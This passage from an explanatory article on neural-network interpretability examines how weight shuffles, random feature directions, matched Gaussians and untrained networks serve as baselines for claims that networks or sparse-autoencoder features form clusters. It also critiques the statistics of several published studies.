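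In larger networks, a low n-cut can be rare among the possible shuffles. A network with four inputs, four outputs and eight strong weights can form two complete blocks, each joining two inputs to two outputs. Its n-cut is again 0.2, but only 18 of the 12,870 possible arrangements of the strong weights (1 in 715) have an n-cut that low.

### Results by type of network

Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). They also trained small convolutional networks on the same data, and larger VGG convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They measured each network after ordinary training and again after pruning, which sets 90% of the weights to zero while training continues. Some runs used dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. Others penalised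 the absolute size (L1) or squared size (L2) of the weights.

The table shows how many networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled copies. About 1 network in 51 would do so by chance.

| Network and data | Training method | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Plain | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| | Dropout | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| | L1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
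| | L2 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Small convolutional networks, same data | Plain | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| | Dropout | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| | L1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| | L2 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Plain | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | Dropout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| | L1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | L2 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | Dropout and L2 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Perceptrons trained with dropout and pruning provide the clearest support. On MNIST their average n-cut was 8.35, against 9.25 for their shuffles, a gap of about 23 standard deviations. The gap in connection strength is modest, as about 70% of an average group's connection strength still led out of the group, compared with 77% in the shuffles. For comparison, Filan and colleagues also planted groups before training by strengthening the initial weights within ten random sets of neurons and weakening those between them. After training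 on MNIST without dropout or pruning, these networks scored 5.75, whereas networks with ordinary starting weights scored 8.88.

Pruning did not make the small convolutional networks relatively clusterable. In plain networks trained on MNIST, it lowered the n-cut from 10.69 to 10.46, but it lowered that of their shuffled versions further, from 10.67 to 10.03, so the pruned networks were less clusterable than random arrangements of their own weights. Most of the VGG networks were not relatively clusterable, and nearly all the exceptions combined dropout with pruning. Filan and colleagues note that pruning is not standard practice for such networks.

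They also tested six published networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 100 shuffles each. Five had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffles, and the sixth, Inception-V3, had a lower n-cut than 99. Some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125 and its shuffles averaged 4.185, a difference of 1.4%, but the shuffles varied so little that this was about 60 standard deviations. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six, 2.91, but its shuffles averaged 2.94. Its low n-cut therefore comes almost entirely from properties that the shuffle preserves, and Filan and colleagues attribute it to the network's modular design.

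### Tasks built for parallel processing

If clusters reflect parts of a network that compute different things, networks trained on tasks with separable parts should be more clusterable. Filan and colleagues built two kinds of dataset to test this.

Each picture in the "halves" datasets contains two narrowed images side by side. In the "same" version, both images belong to one class, and the network has to identify that class. In the "diff" version, the classes are random, and the network has to give the last digit of the sum of the two class numbers. A network could solve the "diff" task by processing each half separately and combining the results at the end. Perceptrons trained on the "diff" version had lower n-cuts than all 50 shuffled networks in 20 of 20 measurements, before and after pruning, compared with 13 of 20 for the "same" version. The absolute n-cuts did not follow this pattern,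 as "diff" networks had lower n-cuts than "same" networks on MNIST but higher ones on Fashion-MNIST.

The "stack" datasets adapt the idea to convolutional networks, which treat all positions in an image alike, by stacking the two images in separate input channels. The "diff" networks beat all their shuffles in 4 of 20 measurements, all before pruning, and the "same" networks did so in none. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most networks whose task gave an obvious reason to split the work still failed the test.

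In another experiment, Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST with pictures of vertical lines for the network to count. If separate groups of neurons handled the two kinds of picture, the mixture should have given a lower n-cut than either dataset alone. Instead, the n-cut was between the two. For pruned networks without dropout, it was 7.96 for the mixture, compared with 8.88 for digits and 7.36 for lines.

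Training perceptrons on random pixels with random labels helps to separate the effect of learning from the effect of the task. With 60,000 such images, the networks learned nothing, and none of the 20 was relatively clusterable after pruning. With 3,000 images and no dropout, all 10 networks memorised the labels, and each had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. The average was 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffles, similar to the result for MNIST. Relative clusterability thus appeared when the networks fitted their data. But random labels have no subtasks, so this kind of clusterability does not show that a network has divided a task into meaningful parts.

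### Disconnected fragments

The n-cut normally penalizes tiny groups, since a lone neuron adds a full point. But a small group with almost no outside connections adds almost nothing, and twelve such groups would bring the n-cut close to zero. Filan and colleagues occasionally found near-zero scores in networks trained with the L2 penalty. The clustering had picked out small, effectively disconnected groups and left most of the network undivided. In these cases they retrained until the n-cut was well above zero, reasoning that the near-zero score did not describe most of the network.

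This was a reasonable judgement, but it excluded some networks from the L2 results because of their scores. The paper doesn't describe an equivalent rule for shuffled copies. The retraining removed trained networks with very low n-cuts, so it biased the results against the claim that trained networks are clusterable.

Fragments may also explain some of the cases where trained networks scored much worse than their shuffles. Pruned MNIST perceptrons trained with the L1 penalty had an average n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffles averaged only 2.72. Plain VGG networks scored 8.19 before pruning, against 3.82 for their shuffles. A likely cause is that these networks have a few very large weights and many tiny ones. Shuffling can place a large weight between two neurons whose other connections are all weak, and the pair then forms a nearly isolated group. If so, these comparisons are weak evidence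 on whether the main body of the trained network has groups.

Clustering was less stable for the large ImageNet models, so Filan and colleagues started k-means from 100 random positions instead of the usual 10. A network's n-cut is the score of the grouping the algorithm finds, which may not be the best one. If the algorithm misses the best grouping more often on the shuffled graphs than on the real one, the comparison overstates how clusterable the real network is.

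### Shuffling only the nonzero weights

Pruning removes some connections, and the pattern of those that remain might contain groups even if the sizes of their weights do not matter. To test this, the researchers shuffled only the nonzero weights, which changes the strengths of the remaining connections but not their positions. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 paper replaced, lists the results for 60 pruned perceptrons, each divided into four groups and compared with 320 shuffles of each kind. The CIFAR-10 images were in greyscale. The table shows how many networks out of 10 beat all shuffles.

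| Data | Dropout | All weights shuffled | Nonzero weights shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 7 | 7 |
| MNIST | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 | 2 |

Ten Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout passed the test against ordinary shuffles, but none passed against the stricter shuffle, which moves only the nonzero weights. Their p-values under the stricter shuffle ranged from 0.03 to 0.25, so they still tended to be more clusterable than their shuffles, but the pattern of surviving connections accounted for much of the effect. With dropout, that pattern became far more clusterable. On MNIST, shuffling all weights gave n-cuts near 2.04, shuffling only the nonzero ones gave about 1.90, and the trained networks scored about 1.84, so roughly two thirds of the gap between the networks and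 their ordinary shuffles came from which connections survived.

Both papers plot a few representative networks and conclude that the networks are more clusterable "in all cases" than one would expect from their connection pattern. The full results support this for most MNIST networks, but not for Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout or for CIFAR-10 networks.

Each p-value in these results equals $(1 + r)/321$, where $r$ is the number of the 320 shuffles that did at least as well as the real network. In every case $r$ is a multiple of ten, which would be extremely unlikely if the shuffles were independent. Perhaps each list of 320 contains only 32 different shuffles, each counted ten times. The smallest possible p-value would then be 1/33, or about 0.03, instead of the 0.003 in the paper.

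### What changed between the 2020 and 2021 papers

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls its clusters modules and concludes that learning and pruning select for modularity, but its results were mixed. Before pruning, all ten CIFAR-10 perceptrons trained without dropout were less clusterable than all their shuffled versions. After pruning, one was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions, and five were still less clusterable than all of theirs. The paper reports these five results and describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

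The 2021 paper tests many more kinds of network than the 2020 paper but makes weaker claims. Filan and colleagues replaced "modular" in the title with "clusterability", and say that trained networks are "often" clusterable relative to their shuffles, which they describe as giving hope that networks are modular in some sense. The change in wording matters because a module in the everyday sense has its own function, and weights alone cannot show that. Testing function requires lesions, which the 2020 paper tried on one network. The 2021 paper leaves out the CIFAR-10 perceptrons, though its convolutional results include many failures.

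The papers also use different numbers of groups, four in 2020 and twelve in 2021. The main results for pruned MNIST and Fashion-MNIST perceptrons hold with 4, 7 or 10 groups but not with 2, when none of the 40 networks beat its shuffles. One possible reason is that the smallest cut that divides a layered network in two separates its early layers from its late ones. Shuffling within layers would barely affect such a cut, because it leaves each layer's total weight unchanged. The CIFAR-10 perceptrons complicate this explanation, because 18 of 20 beat their shuffles with two groups. Researchers who call a network clusterable therefore need to state the number of groups.

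### Neurons with unequal total weight

Shuffling all of a layer's weights breaks up groups of neurons, but it also makes the neurons more alike. In a trained network, some neurons may have many strong connections and others almost none. After a shuffle, each neuron has a random sample of the layer's weights, so their total weights tend to be similar. A trained network can therefore differ from its shuffled versions even if its neurons form no groups. Shuffling only the nonzero weights partly solves this problem, because each neuron keeps its number of connections but not their total strength.

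In the network of four neurons, every neuron has a total strength of 1 when the strong weights join separate pairs, but when both strong weights leave A, the totals of A and B are 1.8 and 0.2. The ordinary shuffle therefore changes the totals along with the grouping. A shuffle that kept every neuron's total at 1 would allow only the two arrangements with an n-cut of 0.2, so the p-value would be 1. Stricter shuffles test a narrower hypothesis and leave fewer arrangements to compare.

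Researchers who study wiring diagrams of animal brains, called connectomes, often use such shuffles. They usually pick two connections, say A to B and C to D, and replace them with A to D and C to B, so every neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) used a version in which each connection's weight also stays with its source, so every neuron keeps its total outgoing weight. The study made 1,000 shuffled copies, aiming for ten swaps per connection in each. The same method would work in a layered artificial network if each swap involved only connections between the same two layers.

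The choice of shuffle can change a conclusion. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks, wired like part of a fruit fly's visual system, to detect motion. They seemed to learn faster and with less activity than randomly wired networks when both kinds started from weights already trained for the fly's wiring. When both started from the same random weights, the advantage in learning disappeared and the gap in activity shrank from 1.21 to 0.03. The remaining gap disappeared when the random wiring also kept each neuron's number of connections.

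In that last comparison, Dhiman made only 0.17 swaps per connection, so at least two thirds of the fly's connections stayed in place. A shuffled network this similar to the original might show no difference even if the wiring mattered.

### Weight graphs of transformers

Later studies applied graph clustering to transformers, the design behind most language models, but used baselines other than weight shuffling. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) adapted the spectral method to one layer at a time and measured the share of squared weight that falls inside clusters. With two clusters, the share was 0.6 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.5 expected by chance, and results were similar for the small language model Pythia-70m. They concluded that the clusters are highly entangled.

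Even that small excess may overstate how strongly the neurons are grouped. The chance value of 0.5 applies to a grouping fixed in advance, but a clustering algorithm would usually exceed 0.5 on shuffled weights too.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) mapped connections between attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. A head passes information to later heads by adding to a shared list of activations that they read from. For each pair of heads, Wang measured how well the directions written by the earlier head match those read by the later one, and compared the result with randomly rotated versions of the pair. Nearly 90% of pairs in the trained GPT-2 lay more than two standard deviations from chance, compared with about 4% in an untrained copy.

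Wang then kept the strongest links for each type and distance, and used the Louvain algorithm to divide the resulting graph of 133 heads and 717 links. The division had five communities and a modularity of 0.283. Nine more runs using new seeds agreed well with the first (average ARI 0.84).

The rotations test individual links, and the paper reports no comparison of its communities with those in shuffled graphs. An approximation by Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral gives a modularity of about 0.27 for a random graph with the same number of heads and links. The estimate is rough because it ignores link strength and layer order, but it means the paper's modularity of 0.283 is not by itself evidence of communities. Wang found stronger evidence for one of the five communities by switching it off.

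*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which introduces a language model meant to link transformers with models of the brain, compares modularity with random baselines. As weaker connections were added to a graph of 8,192 neurons, the modularity of random graphs and of random matrices with a similar factored form quickly fell to zero, while the trained model's modularity stayed high with more than a million connections. This is better evidence of grouping than a modularity score alone. However, the model's connection strengths are very uneven, so a shuffle that kept each neuron's total strength would be a stricter test.

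The formula for modularity partly corrects for such differences, because the expected number of connections between two neurons depends on their totals. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), a study of networks trained by reinforcement learning, uses the weighted form of this correction. But the formula also includes expected connections between layers that have none. Suppose a network has four equal layers, and every neuron connects to all neurons in the next layer with the same weight. Grouping layers 1 and 2 together, and layers 3 and 4 together, puts two thirds of the weight inside the groups, compared with an expected half. The modularity is 0.17, although the only structure is the order of the layers. A shuffle within layers preserves that order, so the shuffled copies would have the same modularity.

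## Feature clusters compared with random data and untrained networks

Shuffling weights tests groups of neurons because weights connect neurons. The features of an SAE have no such connections, so researchers need other baselines for feature clusters. They shuffle the cluster labels, replace the features' directions with random ones, compare the features with a single cloud without clusters, or repeat the analysis on an untrained network. *The Geometry of Concepts*, by Li and colleagues, uses the first three.

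### Grouping features that fire together

Li and colleagues investigated whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. They call their groups of features "lobes", by analogy with animal brains, where neurons with related functions often lie near each other.

The SAE came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and has about 41 active features on an average token. A feature counted as firing if its activation was above 1. The text came from the Pile, a large public collection that includes code, scientific papers and chat logs. Each of the 50,000 documents supplied at most four blocks of 256 tokens. In blocks this long, two features can fire together by responding to different words, so the groups tend to match types of document.

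Li and colleagues tried five ways of turning these counts into a similarity score. The one that best matched the features' directions was the phi coefficient,

$$\phi = \frac{N n_{ij} - n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i (N - n_i)\, n_j (N - n_j)}}.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of blocks, $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of blocks in which features $i$ and $j$ fire, and $n_{ij}$ is the number in which both fire. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

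Suppose two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they are independent, both fire in about 10 blocks and phi is about 0. If both fire in 50, phi is (1,000 × 50 − 100 × 100)/90,000, or 0.44. A simpler score, the fraction of blocks in which both fire or neither does, rises only from 0.82 to 0.90, because neither feature fires in most blocks.

Spectral clustering with $k = 2$ split the features roughly in half, with one group for code and mathematics and one for English text. With $k = 3$, it mainly split the English group into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. All five similarity scores produced the group for code and mathematics.

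To name the groups, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which group had the largest share of its features firing in each block. They then tallied the results by type of document. The tallies describe the groups but hardly test them, because Li and colleagues had formed each group from features that fire in the same kinds of block.

### 954 standard deviations and an effect of 0.06

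Li and colleagues ran two tests of whether the lobes match the features' directions. The first, the shuffled-label test described earlier, compares the lobes with clusters based on direction. The real AMI was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled average.

The second test used a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. The classifier was trained on 80% of the features and tested on the rest. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the average for random directions. The paper concludes that the lobes are "not a statistical fluke".

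The effects behind these numbers are more modest. The charts in the first version of Li and colleagues' paper show an AMI of about 0.06, where identical groupings would score 1. The classifier's accuracy is about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for random directions. Both results are probably for the division into two lobes, since guessing between two groups gives 0.5, but the caption doesn't state the number of clusters. With other numbers of clusters, the AMI stayed below 0.3.

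If both groupings split the features in half, an AMI of 0.06 means that about 64% of features fall into matching halves, compared with 50% by chance.

The number of standard deviations is large mostly because the SAE has many features. When two unrelated groupings each divide $n$ items into equal halves, shuffling gives AMI values with a standard deviation of about $1/n$. Neuronpedia's online catalogue entry for this SAE, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, lists 16,384 features, so the standard deviation is about 0.00006 and an AMI of 0.06 lies nearly 1,000 standard deviations above chance. The same AMI would lie about 6 standard deviations above chance with 100 features and about 60,000 with a million.

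The standard deviation of accuracy is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test features, so testing four times as many features would double the number of standard deviations above chance for a given accuracy. The published figure of 74 standard deviations is hard to reconstruct. If a classifier guesses on 3,277 features (20% of the total), its accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.009, so even a perfect score would be 57 standard deviations above chance. Li and colleagues may have averaged over several splits.

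The classifier probably did better than the clusters because it was fitted to find the combination of coordinates that best predicts the lobes, while clustering by direction was not. The directions therefore reflect the difference between code and prose, but that difference does not seem to be the main division among them.

### What these two baselines leave open

Shuffling the labels keeps the group sizes but breaks any link between a feature's firing and its direction. Random directions break the same link and also remove the overall distribution of the real directions. Beating both baselines shows that features that fire together tend to point in similar directions. Li and colleagues also found this relation without clusters. Features with similar directions had a higher phi than random pairs, and the difference was larger at layer 12 than at layer 0.

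As noted earlier, such a relation does not require groups. Suppose every feature has one score for how much more it fires on code than on prose, and another for its position along some direction in the model. Let the two scores form a single two-dimensional bell curve with a correlation of $r$, so that no gap divides the features on either score. If both scores are cut at the median, the share of features in matching halves is

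$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

With $r = 0.43$, this share is 64% and the AMI is again 0.06, which for 16,384 features is about 950 standard deviations above chance. A smooth continuum cut in two could therefore produce the paper's first result. It could also produce the second, since a correlation of 0.81 along the best direction would allow an accuracy of 0.8.

The groups may also come from the text. Features for the words "def" and "return" will fire in the same blocks whatever the network has learned, because programs contain both words. Google's PAIR research team made a clustered map of 16,384 features from the same family of SAEs and found that many of them respond to code. The team thinks this probably reflects the training data.

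Simple token counts can also recover many feature groups. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) clustered features of the language model GPT-2 Small using graphs of the tokens that occur together near each feature's strong activations. They found families of features for punctuation, scripts and code-like patterns. But a baseline that only counted tokens had a higher overall purity (0.854) than the graph method, where purity is the share of items that belong to the most common type in their cluster.

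It is harder to predict whether features that fire together would also have similar directions in an untrained network. Researchers could test this by fitting an SAE to an untrained copy of Gemma and repeating the analysis, but Li and colleagues do not report doing so.

The SAE itself may also create groups. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who studied clusters of features that fire together, warn that SAEs tend to give each item its own feature. In one model, for example, the features for the days of the week lie on a circle. An SAE may represent the days as separate features even if the model uses the circle as a whole. A cluster of these features would then be a single variable that the SAE has split into several features. Comparisons with shuffled labels or random directions cannot detect this, because both start from the finished SAE.

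### Parallelograms that appear after a projection

*The Geometry of Concepts* also looks for small-scale patterns. If one direction in the model stands for "capital of", the vector from Austria to Vienna should be similar to the vector from Switzerland to Bern. Li and colleagues computed the differences between pairs of vectors and grouped them with k-means, expecting one cluster per relation. At first they found mostly noise, partly because differences in word length, which are unrelated to meaning, dominated the comparison.

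They then applied linear discriminant analysis to the model's activations for word pairs with known relations. This method finds the projection that best separates labelled groups. It made the clusters much tighter, but some tightening is inevitable. When there are fewer pairs than dimensions, the method can usually separate even randomly labelled groups perfectly. Li and colleagues do not report a fair baseline, which would shuffle the labels, refit the projection and measure how tight the false clusters become.

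In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenged another result on the geometry of concepts, from a prize-winning paper, by obtaining similar results from random data.

### Comparing the cloud of features with a Gaussian

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues first compared the overall shape of the cloud of feature directions with a round Gaussian, which is equally wide in every direction. The real cloud is much wider in some directions than in others, and its variances, ordered from largest to smallest, fall roughly as a power law. The fall was steepest in the middle of the model, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12, compared with −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. This rules out a round cloud but doesn't show that the features form clusters, because a single long, thin cloud would also differ from a round Gaussian.

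The paper then compares the cloud with a matched Gaussian, using entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same covariance. The paper defines "clustering entropy" as the matched Gaussian's entropy minus the cloud's, and concludes from it that the features are strongly clustered.

However, any non-Gaussian shape lowers the entropy, whether or not the data has clusters. SigClust at least tests whether a Gaussian would split into two groups equally well, whereas this comparison doesn't involve groups. The table gives examples for one-dimensional data, in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.

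| Data | Number of clusters | Entropy below the matched Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly filled line | None | 0.18 |
| Exponential distribution, with one peak and a long tail | None | 0.42 |
| Two equal bell curves, six standard deviations apart | Two | 0.46 |

The exponential distribution has no gaps, yet it scores almost as high as two well-separated clusters.

The printed formula for the Gaussian's entropy also seems to contain an error. In $d$ dimensions, the entropy is

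$$H_{\text{gauss}} = \frac{d}{2}\left(1 + \log 2\pi\right) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log \lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the cloud's main axes. The paper leaves out the second factor of one half. For a bell curve with a variance of 4, the correct entropy is 2.11 and the printed formula gives 2.81.

The error would be large for the SAE features. Their directions have length 1, so their variances add up to at most 1. Li and colleagues kept the 100 main axes, so the average variance is at most 0.01, and the printed formula would make the Gaussian's entropy at least 230 nats too low. The formula for the features' own entropy also lacks a standard term for the volume of a ball, which is about −91 nats in 100 dimensions, unless the paper's constant $\Psi$ includes it. Both errors would make the features look less clustered than they are by the paper's measure, so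 neither can explain the positive result. But the first error would vary from layer to layer and could distort comparisons between layers. The errors may be only in the printed formulas, which could be checked against the project's code.

The paper also contradicts itself about which layers have the strongest clustering. According to the main text, features are most strongly clustered in the middle layers, which by the paper's definition means that clustering entropy is high there. But according to the chart's caption, clustering entropy is lower in the middle layers. Perhaps the caption refers to ordinary entropy.

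A fairer comparison would draw 16,384 points from the matched Gaussian and estimate their entropy with the same method, because entropy estimates can be far off in 100 dimensions. Testing for clusters would also require clustering both sets of points and comparing how well separated the clusters are in each.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

The baselines so far don't show whether training produced the features' structure. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests this for single features, not clusters. Its results still matter for clusters because the features of an untrained network may also form groups.

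They fitted SAEs to five versions of Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights:

- the trained model;
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input and output;
- the original model before its first training step;
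- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every input token, so that a word never had the same representation twice.

Heap and colleagues then measured how well another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, could explain the features. For each of 100 features from each SAE, the model generated an explanation from passages on which the feature fired. In the main test, the model used the explanation to predict whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones on which the feature fired. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

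In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near 0.5. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, and this gap narrowed as models grew. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the trained and randomised models about equally well. Fitting the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern in the two models tested.

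The explanation scores also changed little with the quality of the SAE. In the model with 1 billion weights, an SAE with a very small dictionary and only four active features per token reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE but had similar explanation scores.

The trained and randomised models did differ in the kinds of features they produced. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the randomised models, because most of their features responded to one or a few tokens. One feature of a randomised model fired on "Stark" in the town name Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. Another, from the model before training, fired on "trainers" whether the word meant tennis coaches or shoes. Unlike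 the trained model, the randomised models had hardly any features that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their explanations.

Such single-token features could easily form clusters, because features for programming words would fire together in code and features for chemical terms would fire together in scientific papers. An SAE on an untrained network might therefore produce lobes like those Li and colleagues found, although nobody has reported testing this.

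A random network could give interpretable features for either of two reasons. First, text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of all possible words, and a random network may preserve this sparsity. If an input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, so the same few items are active and only their directions have changed. Second, a random network may make its inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for both in small simulations, but did not determine which matters more in language models.

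The result may not extend to other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, does not correspond to a single input symbol. Heap and colleagues also stress that SAEs may well capture more from trained language models than from random ones, and that average explanation scores do not reflect the difference.

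### Randomising the autoencoder

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose encoder or decoder stayed at random values while the rest was trained. When a classifier used five features to detect a concept, the partly random SAEs scored only 3–8% lower. Good results on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions, or that clusters of its directions reflect the model.

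A random SAE can score higher than a trained one. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares trained SAEs on image networks with untrained, random ones. The reference is a second model trained to recognise concepts that people had labelled. One score, coverage, measures how well sums of SAE directions can rebuild the reference model's directions. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, coverage was 0.01 for the trained SAE and 0.91 for the random one, probably because random directions spread over the whole space, so sums of them can approximate almost any direction.

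Without the random baseline, a coverage of 0.91 would have looked like a success. Another score had the opposite result, with the trained SAE's activations explaining 76% of the variance in the reference concepts, compared with 20% for the random SAE.

### Dead salmon in interpretability

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The software tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks needs similar checks.

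The paper's example is BERT, a language model from Google, with random weights. The paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model, averaged the activations over each sentence, and found the main axes of variation in every layer. Several axes correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A correction for multiple tests would remove most or all of these correlations, but a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance. This can happen in a random network because sentences with different words still produce different activations.

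*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing results with a family of null networks. Researchers can randomise all weights, or only those of one block of layers, to find out where a result comes from. They can also use a checkpoint from early in training to see whether the result was already there, or rotate the activations at random.

Rotating the activations mixes the neurons, so it can test whether a result depends on the particular neurons. It can't test whether inputs form separate clusters, because it keeps all distances between them the same, and k-means therefore finds the same groups with the same silhouette score.

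The test runs the same analysis on the real network and on many null networks, then computes a p-value with the earlier formula. The paper applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null networks for each task.

| What the probe predicted | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer did better than guessing | No layer did significantly better |
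| Parts of speech (BERT) | Accuracy was highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers did significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places (Pythia with 160 million weights) | The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance | The last layers did better, by about 25 standard deviations |

The third task kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest of the network. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered the explained variance to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Most of the information about places was therefore already in the embeddings.

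The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretation can go wrong, and all four apply to clusters:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the sample, seed or settings, or on running many tests without correction. An example is a cluster that appears in only one of ten runs.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly, for instance when researchers describe a smooth continuum as five groups.
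- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well. A ring of evenly spaced points can be cut into quarters anywhere.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** Researchers measure one thing and conclude another, for example by using a high silhouette score as evidence that the network relies on a cluster.

Repeated runs and standard statistics deal with estimation error. Null networks help mainly with the fourth problem, because they separate what training added from what was already in the input. They do not solve non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the most serious of the four, because a cluster can score higher than those in every null network even when another grouping of the same features fits just as well.

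### What a match with an untrained network means

Clusters that appear in both trained and untrained networks may reflect real structure rather than artefacts, because untrained networks contain structure from their inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the layers of BERT that failed its test for parts of speech still carry information about them, much of which is present in the token embeddings and survives random layers. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that an SAE on a random network may faithfully describe the network's simple computation.

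A match with a random network is therefore evidence against the clusters being learned, but it leaves other claims about them open. For example, code and prose already differ as text, so a random network may separate them. A trained model may still use that difference to predict the next word. Comparing it with a random network cannot show whether it does, because the random network was not trained to predict anything.

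Features may also differ even when their average scores match, as with the single-token features of Heap and colleagues. A better comparison would cover which features fall into each cluster and how much the trained network improves on the untrained one. If an untrained network's clusters separate code from prose with an AMI of 0.05, and a trained network's clusters do so with an AMI of 0.06, training accounts for only a small part of the result.

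The table shows which explanation each baseline rules out when the real result is clearly stronger. None of these baselines tests whether the clusters are reproducible or whether the network uses them. Testing whether the network uses them requires interventions, and random groups of the same number of features can serve as a baseline.

| Baseline | Explanation it removes | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
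| Shuffled cluster labels | Two groupings agree by chance | None of the four, only a relation between two kinds of similarity |
| Random feature directions | Any directions would predict the groups equally well | None of the four, only a relation between firing and direction |
| Entropy of a matched Gaussian | The features form one Gaussian cloud | None of the four, because shapes without clusters also pass |
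| Matched Gaussian, clustered like the real data | A single Gaussian cloud would split equally well | Separation, unless the cloud is single but not Gaussian |
| Network with all weights random | The input and the architecture are enough | Learned origin |
| Random network with trained embeddings | The input, the architecture and the embeddings are enough | Learned origin in the later layers |
| Early checkpoint | The result was already there at that stage | Learned origin later in training |
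| Randomly rotated activations | Any set of axes would do as well as the neurons | None of the four, only a special role for single neurons |
| Random or partly random SAE | Fitting the whole SAE makes no difference | None of the four, only that fitting the SAE matters |

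## Repeating the clustering with new seeds, samples and settings

A cluster can beat all these baselines and still not reappear when researchers repeat the analysis. Those who call their clusters stable may have repeated any of four steps, and repeating each one tests something different.

| What researchers renew | What they keep | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The seed of the clustering algorithm | Inputs, SAE and network | The algorithm stops at different solutions for the same data |
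| The sample of inputs | SAE and network | The clusters depend on the texts or images in the sample |
| The SAE | Network | Several dictionaries fit the network, and the clusters depend on which one the SAE found |
| The network | Architecture and training data | The clusters belong to one training run |

A new network also needs a new SAE and a new run of the clustering algorithm, so if two networks produce different clusters, the difference could come from any of these steps. Researchers have to repeat each step separately to find the source.

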